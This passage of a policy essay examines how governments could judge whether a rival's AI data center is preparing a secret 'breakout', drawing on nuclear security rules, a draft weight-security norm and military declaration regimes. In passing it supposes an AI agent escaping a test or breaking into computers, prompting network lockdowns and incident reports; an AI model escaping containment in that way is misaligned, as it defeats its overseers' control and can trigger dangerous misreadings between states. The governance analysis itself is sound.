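Arnold's concern about missed breakouts also affects how a government will use a low probability. Let $A$ be the harm from attacking an innocent site and $M$ the harm from failing to stop a real breakout. If an attack would work and waiting would bring no new information, attacking looks better than doing nothing when

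$$pM > (1-p)A.$$

If the government puts the chance that its rival is preparing a breakout at 93 percent, it would attack even if it thought a missed breakout much less harmful than a mistaken attack. At 14 percent, it would attack only if it thought a missed breakout more than about six times as harmful as a mistaken attack. Many governments might then hold back, but one that expects a breakout to end its independence might not. Correcting the arithmetic therefore helps only if the government isn't already desperate.

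Hendrycks and Khoja count Arnold's errors among the dangers that exist with or without a deterrence regime. They argue that their regime would reduce these dangers by encouraging states to talk, clarify what they would not tolerate and agree on verification.

But their own test of a rival's intent, which combines hardening, refused transparency and persistence after sabotage, can make misreading worse. Sabotage can push an innocent owner into all three, so an analyst who treated them as independent evidence would make the 93 percent mistake.

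In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI reach a conclusion closer to Arnold's. They argue that a regime based on threats of sabotage stays stable only while AI projects are highly visible and easy to sabotage. They think both conditions probably hold while the best models need many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. If it does, an analyst might miss the smaller project that mattered while clearly seeing a harmless campus.

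### Copying an innocent owner

A state planning a breakout can also study the indicators and try to look like an innocent owner. It might delay fortifying a site until a neighbor makes a public threat, or keep selling an old model while using a better one itself. Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress.

When owners planning a breakout imitate innocent ones, both suspicious and reassuring signs become weaker evidence. Suppose 60 percent of owners planning a breakout would stop selling their best models, compared with 10 percent of innocent owners. Stopping sales then multiplies the odds that an owner is planning a breakout by 6, and continuing them cuts those odds by more than half. If half of the planners who would have stopped keep selling for show, stopping multiplies the odds by only 3. Continuing then cuts them by less than a quarter, so an analyst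 shouldn't be much reassured that a product is still on sale.

The analyst should give more weight to behavior that uses up resources a breakout needs. A rival can make public statements and obtain security certificates without giving up much, but chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. If the example campus gave 60 percent of its chips to outside customers, a training run that would otherwise take 100 days would take 250.

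A company could keep a small service running for show with few chips, so the volume of sales matters more than whether a product exists. A gigawatt campus that serves customers should earn about $10 billion a year, so a company that earns a tenth of that is probably using most of its chips for something else. That other use may well be ordinary training, and companies seldom report revenue by site, so a sudden fall in the share of chips serving customers is more informative than a low share.

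Openness among staff is also hard to fake. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers it plausible that companies would want to automate AI research in secret. One common objection it lists is that the risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know. An owner hiding such a project takes that risk when it lets its researchers travel, change jobs and talk to outsiders. It could send a few uninformed employees to conferences as cover, so the analyst should check whether the people who train its best models are still visible to outsiders.

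An owner gives up more by leaving a site vulnerable than by sending any other signal of defensive intent. If it protects its cooling towers against Iranian drones but leaves them exposed to a superpower, it forgoes protection that a breakout would need. The signal is misleading if the important work has moved to a hidden site, so the analyst should keep tracing chips even when the visible campus looks harmless.

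### Writing down the estimate

Suppose that within a year the owner of the example campus has added interceptors, blast walls and a month's supply of diesel. The owner's leading researchers have stopped publishing, but it still sells its newest model in large volumes. Fear of a missile attack would explain all the physical measures, so the analyst counts them as one piece of evidence, which multiplies the odds of breakout preparation by 3. The researchers' silence has a different cause and multiplies the odds by another 3, while the strong sales halve them. Starting from 5 percent, the analyst gets about 19 percent. Starting points of 1 and 20 percent would give about 4 and 53 percent, and the report to the government should include that range.

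It should also list what would change the figure. If the analyst found that a hostile neighbor had threatened the site before construction began, the ratio for the physical measures might drop to 1.1 and the estimate to about 8 percent. If sales collapsed while the chips kept running, the sales evidence might triple the odds instead of halving them, raising the estimate to about 59 percent. If the company had stopped both selling and publishing because competitors were copying its work, the two signs would share a cause, and the estimate would be only 32 percent.

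The analyst should say how long each question would take to answer. Old news reports and satellite images could settle the question about the threat within days, while a fall in sales might take months to confirm. A government has less reason to act on an estimate of 19 percent if it expects useful evidence next week.

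## Nuclear security rules as a model

A plutonium store has armed guards, double fences and vetted staff, and foreign governments rarely ask why. They expect every state that holds plutonium to guard it, and would worry far more about one that didn't. If AI sites had similar security rules, an analyst could ignore the guards and locks that the rules required and look only at what an owner had built beyond them.

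### How guarding became a duty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, first published advice on guarding nuclear material in 1972. It expanded this advice in a 1975 circular, INFCIRC/225. The current version, Revision 5, is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). It is not binding, because states regard nuclear security as their own responsibility. But *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) notes that many governments treat it as authoritative, and that national regulators often follow its spirit rather than its exact wording.

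Trade rules have made the advice binding on some buyers of nuclear material. Some pairs of countries have agreed to apply INFCIRC/225 to any nuclear material that one supplies to the other, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT). An American export rule, available on the legal reference site FindLaw, requires recipient countries to protect the material at least as well as Revision 5 recommends.

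The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which took effect in 1987, turned part of this into law. The treaty text, as given in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bars members from exporting nuclear material without assurances that it will have the required protection in transit. If material is stolen, the member must tell other states that the theft appears to concern, and members must help to recover it when asked. But the required levels of protection applied only to international transport, so a state could comply while poorly guarding material in storage at home.

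After the attacks of 11 September 2001, growing fear of large-scale terrorism led governments to amend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, according to NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative). The amendment requires each party to protect nuclear material and facilities on its own territory against theft and sabotage, and to put an authority in charge of the rules. States adopted it in July 2005, but it took effect only in May 2016, a month after Nicaragua became the 102nd state to join, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016). The amendment now has 138 parties and the original convention has 165, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*.

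### Matching the guards to the material

The convention sorts material into categories by type and quantity, because a thief who wants a bomb needs enough of the right material. The table gives the main thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor. Uranium-235 is the part of natural uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
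|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g but under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg but under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to between 10% and 20% | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg but under 10 kg |

Suppose a laboratory holds 6 kilograms of uranium-235 in metal enriched to 93 percent, which puts the metal in Category I. When it is stored during a shipment, it must be kept in a fenced area under constant surveillance, where only vetted people may enter and the guards can quickly call for armed help. If the laboratory dilutes the metal to 19 percent, the same 6 kilograms is spread through about 32 kilograms of uranium and falls to Category III, which requires only an area with controlled access. The amount of uranium-235 is unchanged, but a thief would find it much harder to make a bomb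 from the diluted metal.

Used reactor fuel may drop one security category while its radiation exceeds 1 gray per hour at one meter. A thief who stayed that close for several hours would receive an often fatal dose, so the radiation provides some of the protection.

These thresholds apply to theft. For sabotage, governments are supposed to grade protection by the harm an attack could do. A reactor may contain little that a thief could carry away and still need heavy protection, because damage to it could spread radiation over nearby towns.

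### Deciding which attackers to stop

How strong a facility's guards need to be depends on who might attack, so governments write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers the facility must be able to withstand. It might specify how many attackers there are, what they carry and whether an employee helps them. Governments usually publish only an outline and give the details to the operators.

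American regulators test plants against this description with mock attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* mentions an exercise in which the attackers notionally destroyed or damaged an entire set of vital components. When an exercise shows that protection is inadequate, the operator must promptly improve it. A plant can therefore show how its protection performs in a test as well as what equipment it has installed.

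The threat description should include the staff. Insiders were involved in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known, according to NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026). Investigators never identified the insider who sabotaged Belgium's Doel-4 reactor in 2014, but they found that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more surveillance and wider use of rules that require two or three people to be present, measures that did not make the plant harder for a foreign air force to destroy.

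The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) does not require a company seeking a reactor license to design the plant against attack by a foreign government. The company guards against criminals and terrorists, and the U.S. military handles attacks by other countries' armed forces.

The distinction between protecting against terrorists and protecting against armies is less clear in the design of buildings than in law. Since 2009, American regulators have required that new plants be able to survive the crash of a large airliner without a major release of radiation, though they refused to extend the rule to existing reactors. Terrorists could plausibly use an airliner as a weapon, but a building that can survive the crash will also stop some military weapons. A plant can therefore justify very thick walls even if its threat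 description doesn't include foreign armies.

### Secrecy and peer review

Members of the convention don't have to hand over information that would endanger a site's protection. A member that receives confidential information from another may pass it on only with that state's consent. A government can therefore say openly that a store meets the recommendations for Category I while keeping the guards' numbers and positions secret.

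Outsiders can also review the protection without publishing its details. Since 1996 the IAEA has sent teams of foreign experts to countries that ask for them, and by 2023 it had carried out 100 missions in 60 states, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*. A team compares the country's rules and sites with international guidelines and advises on improvements. IAEA photographs show one team visiting a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories, which also works on American nuclear weapons, so a country can evidently show foreign experts one building without showing them the whole laboratory.

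### Why a guarded plutonium store looks innocent

Nuclear security protects material from thieves and saboteurs. A separate system, safeguards, checks that the state itself isn't diverting material to make weapons. Safeguards inspectors visit sites, measure the material and compare it with the state's records. Security rules put plutonium in Category I at 2 kilograms, while inspectors use a threshold of 8 kilograms, the approximate amount from which a state could make its first bomb.

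Guards at nuclear sites still have to admit inspectors, so hiring more of them would do little to help a government divert plutonium. A government with no such plan would have to hire guards anyway to prevent theft. In the terms of the earlier calculations, the likelihood ratio for ordinary guarding is therefore close to 1. Analysts can look to the inspectors' findings for evidence of what the material is for.

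This works only where inspectors can enter. Iran's buried enrichment plant at Fordow looked much more suspicious because Iran had built it in secret. It also doesn't work for military material, which the convention excludes and safeguards generally don't cover. The fences around an American nuclear weapons plant protect a weapons program, but they reveal nothing new because the program is already publicly known.

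Rivals also have reasons to want each other's nuclear sites well guarded. Terrorists could use stolen plutonium anywhere, and radiation from a sabotaged reactor can cross a border. In the 1990s the United States paid for fences and detectors at Russian nuclear sites. A rival might likewise want AI weights guarded if terrorists could use them, but it would have much less reason to help the owner keep a training run going.

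### A draft norm for AI

An AI norm could borrow this structure and start with the weights, since those are what a thief most wants to copy. The draft below sorts weights by the number of calculations used to train the model, but also allows for dangerous models that took less computing. The thresholds are illustrative. Each category requires all the protections of the category below it, plus its own.

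| Category | Unreleased weights it covers | Protection expected | Attackers in the threat description |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ calculations | Guarded servers and records of all access | Burglars and professional hackers |
| II | $10^{26}$ to $10^{27}$ calculations | Staff vetting, few copies, no direct reading of the weights | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees |
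| I | More than $10^{27}$, or any model that tests show could seriously help someone make a biological weapon | Two-person access, a hardware limit on outgoing data, vehicle barriers and drone jamming | Well-resourced terrorists with truck bombs and small drones |

A site would take the category of the most sensitive weights it holds. Weights that anyone can download would have no category, because guarding them achieves nothing. RAND's recent controls for Security Level 3 could supply much of the detail for Category I. Foreign governments could read the published standard to see what to expect at a site.

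The threat description would not include foreign armies. It is harder to decide whether to include foreign intelligence services, because they are among the most capable thieves. The draft does not require owners to stop them, but it should let owners try, as long as the extra controls are confined to the area around the weights.

The draft also needs an upper limit on what an owner can build without explanation. Nuclear rules set only minimums, because nobody objects to extra guards at a reactor. At an AI site, though, deep burial, missile interceptors and completely isolated building controls could alarm a rival. The norm wouldn't ban these measures, but an owner who wanted them would have to give a reason, such as a neighbor that had fired missiles at data centers. A state planning a breakout would then have to choose between drawing attention to its site and leaving it open to interruption.

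Sabotage needs separate grades based on harm to the public. Stopping a training run endangers nobody nearby, so a training campus would need only modest protection against sabotage. A site that runs software for hospitals would need more. An owner could still protect expensive chips for commercial reasons, but couldn't claim that the norm required it to keep training through a war.

Members should also report thefts, as they do under the nuclear convention. IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents. It also notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. Other countries would want to know about such a breach if the attacker had taken dangerous weights. Under the convention, a state that learns of a credible threat to another state's nuclear site is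 also expected to decide how to warn that state. Under a similar rule for AI, even rivals could warn each other of terrorist plots, though no government would report its own plans for sabotage.

### The example campus under the draft

The owner first has to work out the campus's category. If its 1 gigawatt supports 500,000 chips, and each does $10^{15}$ useful calculations a second, the campus does $5 \times 10^{20}$ a second. A training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, therefore takes

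$$5 \times 10^{20} \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 4.3 \times 10^{27}$$

calculations. The model passes the Category I threshold after about 23 days. The owner should have the full protection in place before training starts, since it would be foolish to spend three weeks vetting staff who already have access to the weights.

The campus would then have vetted staff, guarded entrances, barriers against truck bombs, drone jamming and a limit on outgoing data. Most of these measures pass the marginal test anyway. A foreign analyst who saw them would learn only that the owner was following the rules. The owner would not need missile interceptors, a month's supply of diesel or a site under solid rock.

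The owner might install interceptors anyway. In the earlier example of a site in peacetime, 10 percent of innocent owners and 30 percent of owners planning a breakout would protect a site that heavily, so such protection raised the analyst's estimate of the chance of a planned breakout from 5 percent to 14 percent. If the need to explain interceptors deterred more than half of the innocent owners who would otherwise install them, those shares might fall to 4 and 24 percent. Interceptors without a good explanation would then raise the estimate from 5 percent to 24 percent. These numbers are invented, but the norm makes unusual protection more informative only if innocent owners have a reason to stay within the upper limit.

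A peer-review team could check how many people can access the weights, try to enter with false papers and ask staff to respond to a mock theft. It wouldn't need to see the model's code or learn what the researchers are working on. A good review would therefore give a rival some confidence that terrorists can't easily steal the weights, but almost no confidence that the owner isn't automating its research.

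### Calculations are not kilograms

Two kilograms of plutonium is about as useful to a bomb maker today as it was in 1980, but the number of calculations needed to train a dangerous model falls as developers find better methods. If the number falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes $10^{27}$ calculations to train today would take about $4 \times 10^{25}$ in three years. The draft would then put it in Category III, although it would be just as dangerous. Somebody would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and each change would bring more companies under the rules. A developer could also produce a capable model with surprisingly few calculations by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

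Sorting models by dangerous abilities avoids that problem, but teams testing the same model may disagree because one may know better how to get dangerous answers out of it. Laboratories weighing the same piece of plutonium should agree closely, so governments would argue about categories more often than they do with nuclear material. The draft sorts most models by the number of calculations used in training, because outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

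Theft of model weights is also harder to detect and reverse than theft of nuclear material. If a thief takes plutonium, the store weighs less, and recovering the metal solves the problem. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so checking the store may reveal nothing, and recovering one copy doesn't show that there are no others. The convention expects members to locate and recover missing material, but an AI norm would have to rely much more on preventing theft.

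That means relying on computer security, which Revision 5 barely covers. Lackner finds that it mentions cyberattacks in only two paragraphs, and would add computer security throughout the next version, which the IAEA is now preparing. GRS, the German nuclear safety organization, lists that version at step 5 on its page *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*, with member states due to comment at step 8. Lackner also wants the main text to last at least ten years, with technical details in documents that the IAEA can update sooner. An AI norm could likewise keep its categories and duties in a stable text and put its thresholds in an annex.

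### Who would set and check the standard

IAPS proposes that Western governments develop a security standard for AI data centers in phases, beginning with current good practice and ending with protection against the most capable states. Governments could then require it in their own contracts and as a condition of exports. Nuclear exporters spread the IAEA's recommendations in a similar way, and countries that need American chips would have a strong reason to comply.

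But this would be a standard for allies, and one of its aims is to keep out China and Russia. Its final phase would go well beyond the threat description in the draft norm. The export condition also works poorly on China, the rival that matters most to Washington, because Chinese developers can use Huawei's chips. China would have to accept the norm for its own reasons, perhaps because it too fears terrorists with stolen weights.

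The IAEA was 15 years old when it published its first advice on physical protection, and by then the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept inspectors. AI has no comparable body and no accepted safeguards of that kind. Until it has such safeguards, a security norm could make ordinary guards and locks look unremarkable, but it couldn't show that a facility's owner wasn't preparing for a breakout.

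Peer review could start without a new agency, since governments can already invite foreign experts, but the choice of experts matters. *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security*, in Nuclear Engineering International, describes a team from eight countries, all NATO allies of Romania, plus one IAEA staff member. Such a team may give excellent advice, but Beijing would learn little if British and Canadian experts approved an American AI campus. A more useful team would include people from a neutral country that both governments trusted.

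Political interest may also fade. More than 50 leaders attended the nuclear security summits between 2010 and 2016, where groups of states made joint pledges that went beyond the IAEA's advice. NTI (2025) found that most of the 11 IAEA circulars that came out of the summits were dormant, and that only the one on insider threats had gained a new country in five years. Governments could begin with pledges on AI because they are quick to make, but they should write the duties into export licenses and national rules while leaders are still paying attention.

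### Attacks by another state

The nuclear rules help least with the kind of attack that a rival might threaten in a deterrence regime. The amended convention does not cover armed forces in an armed conflict, which come under the laws of war. NTI says that threats from states fall outside the IAEA's traditional work, but argues that attacks on nuclear plants in recent wars have made it impossible to plan only for terrorists. If governments accept that argument, even nuclear operators may find it harder to leave foreign armies out of their threat descriptions.

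Owners of AI facilities in the Gulf already face this problem. The draft lets them explain missile defenses as protection against Iran, but no table of categories can show how much defense would worry China.

The amended convention also states that nothing in it authorizes the use or threat of force against peaceful nuclear sites. An AI norm would need a similar clause, or owners might fear that breaking the upper limit would give a rival an excuse to attack. A government that relies on threats of sabotage would be reluctant to promise never to use force, but it might accept a narrower promise not to attack a site that stays within the limit and has let outsiders confirm that it isn't automating AI research.

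## Declaring protection to rivals

A government that puts missile interceptors beside a data center can explain them to rivals before satellite photographs reveal them. It can do this with a declaration, which tells other states what a site is, how its owner protects it and why. A declaration is easy to make and gives foreign analysts something to compare with the photographs. Governments have exchanged such statements about armies and nuclear plants for decades, with mixed results.

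### What governments already tell each other

The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last updated in 2011, is a set of promises about military openness among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. By 15 December each year, a government must tell the others what land and air units, troops and main weapons it will have on 1 January. It must also give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise with 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armored combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces, and invite observers at 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that sees unusual troop movements can ask for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

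Russia has shown how a government can use the rules for declaring military exercises and still hide what it is doing. The rules don't require advance notice of exercises that a government springs on its own troops. In February 2014 Russia called a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops, some of them near Ukraine, while its soldiers were taking over Crimea. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad, 300 below the threshold for having to invite observers, though some Western governments believed the true figure was several times higher.

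In February 2022, Ukraine used the 48-hour rule to ask about the Russian army on its border. Russia did not answer, and it invaded 13 days after the request. The silence was still informative, because a government running a routine exercise would have had little reason to refuse to answer. Russia stopped sending its annual data in 2023, though most other members still exchange theirs.

The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let members photograph one another's whole territory from unarmed aircraft. A visiting team gave 72 hours' notice before arriving and filed its route at least 24 hours before takeoff. The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck, infrared sensors to 50 centimeters and radar to 3 meters. Any member could get copies of the pictures, so a small country without satellites could study the same ones as a large country.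 The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions. Russia denied breaking the treaty and left in December 2021. More than 30 members remain.

India and Pakistan ask much less of each other. Under a 1988 agreement, neither may attack the other's nuclear installations, and every 1 January each sends the other a list of its own, with latitude and longitude. The lists are secret, and nobody inspects the sites to check them. After the first exchange, in 1992, each side reportedly suspected the other of leaving out an enrichment plant. Yet the two countries made their 35th consecutive exchange in January 2026, less than eight months after they had fired missiles at each other.

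The least demanding arrangement has thus lasted best, probably because it reveals little that the other side's spies don't already know and because radiation from a bombed reactor could drift across the border. A bare list of AI sites might last as well, but it would not help an analyst judge why a blast wall was built.

### Fordow and the timing of a declaration

On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a short letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site, which was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. American officials believed Iran had written only because it had learned that the site had been discovered.

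Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that growing threats of military attack had led it to prepare protected backup centers for various organizations, and that it had assigned one of them, Fordow, to its nuclear program in the second half of 2007. The fear was reasonable, since Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in September 2007. But Western spies had found the plant before Iran declared it, and after that few Western governments accepted the explanation.

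The two sides also disagreed about when Iran had to report Fordow. Under the rule Iran accepted in 1976, a state had to send design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A stricter version, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. Iran accepted the stricter version in 2003, then told the agency in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one because its parliament had never ratified the change. Fordow held no nuclear material in 2009, so Iranian officials said they had reported it well ahead of time.

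The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule alone, because its safeguards agreement allowed changes only by mutual consent. The agency therefore held that Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it. Its legal adviser had conceded in March 2009, in an earlier dispute over the rule, that reporting on the old timetable was hard to call a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. But the agency had satellite images showing construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. If Iran was already building an enrichment plant there before March 2007, it had broken the rule even by its own account of when the rule applied.

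The plant's size added to the suspicion. Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges, which would have needed more than thirty years to enrich one year's fuel for a large power reactor. If Iran had filed the design in 2007, inspectors could have asked about the number of centrifuges before any arrived, and the fear of air attack would have been the obvious explanation for the tunnels.

Announcing a site early doesn't help much if the owner then refuses to discuss it. In September 2020, two months after saboteurs wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, Iran announced that it was building a replacement inside nearby mountains. By April 2025, the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was complaining that Iran had told inspectors the purpose of the tunnels there was none of their business.

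The choice of reporting rule matters most for buried sites. If the example campus takes two years to build above ground, a rival told when the decision to build is made has two years to ask questions. If burial takes three to five times as long, the rival has six to ten years. Under a 180-day rule, the rival has about six months in either case, and a buried site is already under rock when the rival learns of it, which may make an attack look more urgent.

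Owners will also notice that disclosure did not protect Fordow from attack. Inspectors had been visiting it for more than 15 years when American bombers dropped 12 of their heaviest penetrating bombs on it in June 2025. So a government that asks others to declare their sites should expect them to want something in return, such as a promise not to attack a site that stays within agreed limits.

### A specimen declaration

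Suppose the example campus is above ground and has its own gas plant. Its owner fears thieves and terrorists and has installed drone jammers but no missile interceptors. The government sends the declaration below to its rival in confidence, although the owner could publish most of it.

| Field | Specimen entry | What a rival learns | What a thief learns | How coarse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Center of the campus, with any sites that train models jointly with it | Where to look, and which sites to count together | Little, because permits and photographs show the campus | Nearest kilometer, with no plan of the buildings |
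| Capacity | 1,000 megawatts | The largest training run the owner could do there | Roughly how much equipment there is to steal | Nearest 100 megawatts, with no chip models |
| Purpose | Training models for sale, with no fully automated AI research | Whether the owner denies what the rival fears | That the site holds unreleased weights | Shares of computing to the nearest 10 percent, with no model names |
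| Threat protected against | Thieves, including foreign spies, and terrorists with truck bombs and small drones | Which later additions would contradict the statement | Which classes of attacker the owner expects | Classes only, with no numbers of guards |
| Depth of cover | None over the chip halls | That missiles can reach the chips | Nothing useful | Four bands: none, up to 10 meters, 10 to 60 meters, more than 60 meters |
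| Grid link | On-site gas plant, with a grid connection planned | Whether losing the public grid would stop the work | Almost nothing | Connected, planned or none, with no routes for cables or pipes |
| Stored fuel | Less than three days at full power | That the owner has not prepared for a long siege | Little, though a saboteur learns more | Three bands: under 3 days, 3 to 30 days, over 30 days |
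| Network isolation | Outward-only link from the training network, with building controls still connected | Which kinds of remote sabotage remain possible | That a way out for data exists | Type of link, with no speeds, suppliers or addresses |
| Planned changes | 200 more megawatts within two years, and no added cover or interceptors | Whether later construction departs from the plan | Roughly when new equipment will arrive | Half-year periods, and only changes above a threshold |

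The bands should be divided where a rival's conclusion would change. The depth bands follow the reach of Iran's weapons and of the heaviest American bomb, so they show roughly which enemies could still destroy the chips. An exact depth would mainly help someone choose a bomb. Similarly, a rival worried about a breakout mainly wants to know that the site couldn't run for months, but a saboteur who knew it had 52 hours of fuel would know how long to keep the gas pipeline cut.

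Even a rounded figure can be more precise than an outsider's estimate. An analyst who estimates the campus's power at 1,000 megawatts from its cooling equipment, to within a factor of 1.4, knows only that it is between about 700 and 1,400 megawatts. A truthful declaration of 1,000 megawatts, rounded to the nearest 100, narrows the range to between 950 and 1,050.

Chip models are more sensitive to declare. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the Chinese government declared how many Nvidia chips each site held, it would help American officials trace smuggled ones. Asking for megawatts instead avoids this problem, but the rival then has to guess how much computing the chips can do.

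The form's entry on the outgoing link omits the link's speed, which a thief after the weights would most like to know. The entries on fuel, power and building controls are more useful to a saboteur, and the rival receiving them may be the most likely saboteur. An owner has to decide whether reassuring the rival is worth that risk. For the example campus it probably is, because a skilled cyber command would find out about the building controls anyway. A site under regular attack might give those entries only to a neutral government.

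An Emirati owner could use the same form, naming Iran's drones and missiles as the threat and reporting interceptors and up to 10 meters of cover. The Chinese government could then ask whether the protection fits that threat.

### The order of steps

A government can start with a unilateral statement about one site. This needs no negotiation, and if the statement covers only what satellites already show, the government loses little even if the rival offers nothing in return. The statement can still be somewhat credible. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished signals that hurt a leader immediately from signals that hurt only if the leader later goes back on them. A precise public statement is the second type. For example, a government that has said none of its chip halls has overhead cover will have to explain itself if it later builds a tunnel.

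The next step is for both governments to fill in the same form on the same date each year and exchange the results. A shared form makes omissions easier to spot. The governments would have to agree on which sites count. Both sides could check a threshold of 100 megawatts, because satellites would probably find sites that large. But an owner could split a gigawatt campus into eleven sites of about 91 megawatts each and declare none of them, so sites that train a model together should count as one.

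After a year or two of exchanges, the governments can add advance notice of changes. The Vienna Document's 42 days would suit changes an owner can make quickly, such as moving in interceptors or disconnecting the building controls. New halls and tunnels need notice when the owner decides to build them, as in modified Code 3.1. Emergencies need an exception, because if an AI agent gets out of a test, the owner may have to isolate the network within the hour, which looks from outside like the start of a breakout. Russia's surprise exercises are a reason to keep the exception narrow, with an explanation due within, say, 48 hours of the change.

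Agreed limits, such as a ban on burying training sites deep underground, should come last. Negotiators need to know what each side already has before they can set a limit that both would accept, and several years of declarations would give them figures to negotiate over. With limits in place, an honest builder would also know which walls or power plants were prohibited. But four steps at this pace could take most of a decade, and a government that expects a breakout in two years will not wait for the last one.

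### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to need such a form, have been slow to start talking about AI. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024. In September 2026 they discussed AI in their trade talks for the first time, under Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Chinese commerce ministry account in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. After President Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that the US one calls the technology "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Kelly, Mishra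 and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, but they announced no major breakthrough. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next round. It is unclear from public reports whether the officials met then.

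Much of the incident channel still has to be designed. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would trigger a message. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and find technical staff to run the channel. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model would count as an incident and who would answer at each end.

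The incident channel is suited to explaining protection only in the emergency exception. If a developer locked down its whole network after an agent escaped, its government could use the channel to explain why before the rival drew its own conclusion. The annual forms would fit better in the dialogue, although some of their fields concern missiles and air defense, which a treasury is badly placed to discuss.

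Military officials have their own channels. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes a crisis communications group that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and talks held in Shanghai later that month on unsafe military encounters. The two militaries are also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree with each other. A note about new interceptors at a data center could go through the crisis communications group without waiting for the memorandum.

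Running the AI talks inside the trade talks gives them regular meetings and senior leaders, but also exposes them to disputes over chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes that two Chinese ministries objected to the chip rules of 16 November, three days before the leaders met. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides protect the sensitive information in it. Chris McGuire, a former American official whom VOA also quotes, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on at present, though he thinks the dialogue could build confidence. On either view, a short form about a few large sites has better prospects than a treaty, but the form would still need more trust than an accident hotline.

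### How declarations fail

A vague declaration can be true whatever the owner does. If the purpose field says only "research and commercial services", the owner can automate its research without contradicting it. Owners may have innocent reasons for vague wording, since lawyers dislike promises about future products. The form should therefore ask questions that have short answers. For example, it could ask "Does any project on this site run AI research without people directing it?", which is harder to evade than a request to describe the work.

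A government can also list some sites accurately and omit the one that matters, as India and Pakistan each suspected the other of doing. Declaring a national total for advanced chips would help, because the government would have to explain any chips in the total that weren't at a listed site. But it could avoid this by understating the total as well. Researchers expect about a million advanced chips worldwide to remain untraced, enough for two campuses like the one in the example.

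Some governments make honest declarations for years and then stop. Because the Vienna Document is a political promise rather than a treaty, Russia could stop sending data without formally withdrawing. Iran dropped the stricter reporting rule only months before the date when it says it assigned Fordow to its nuclear program. Stopping is therefore a warning, if other governments can tell it from a missed deadline. An AI agreement should require any government that plans to leave to give several months' notice and a reason, and should ask it to keep reporting until it leaves.

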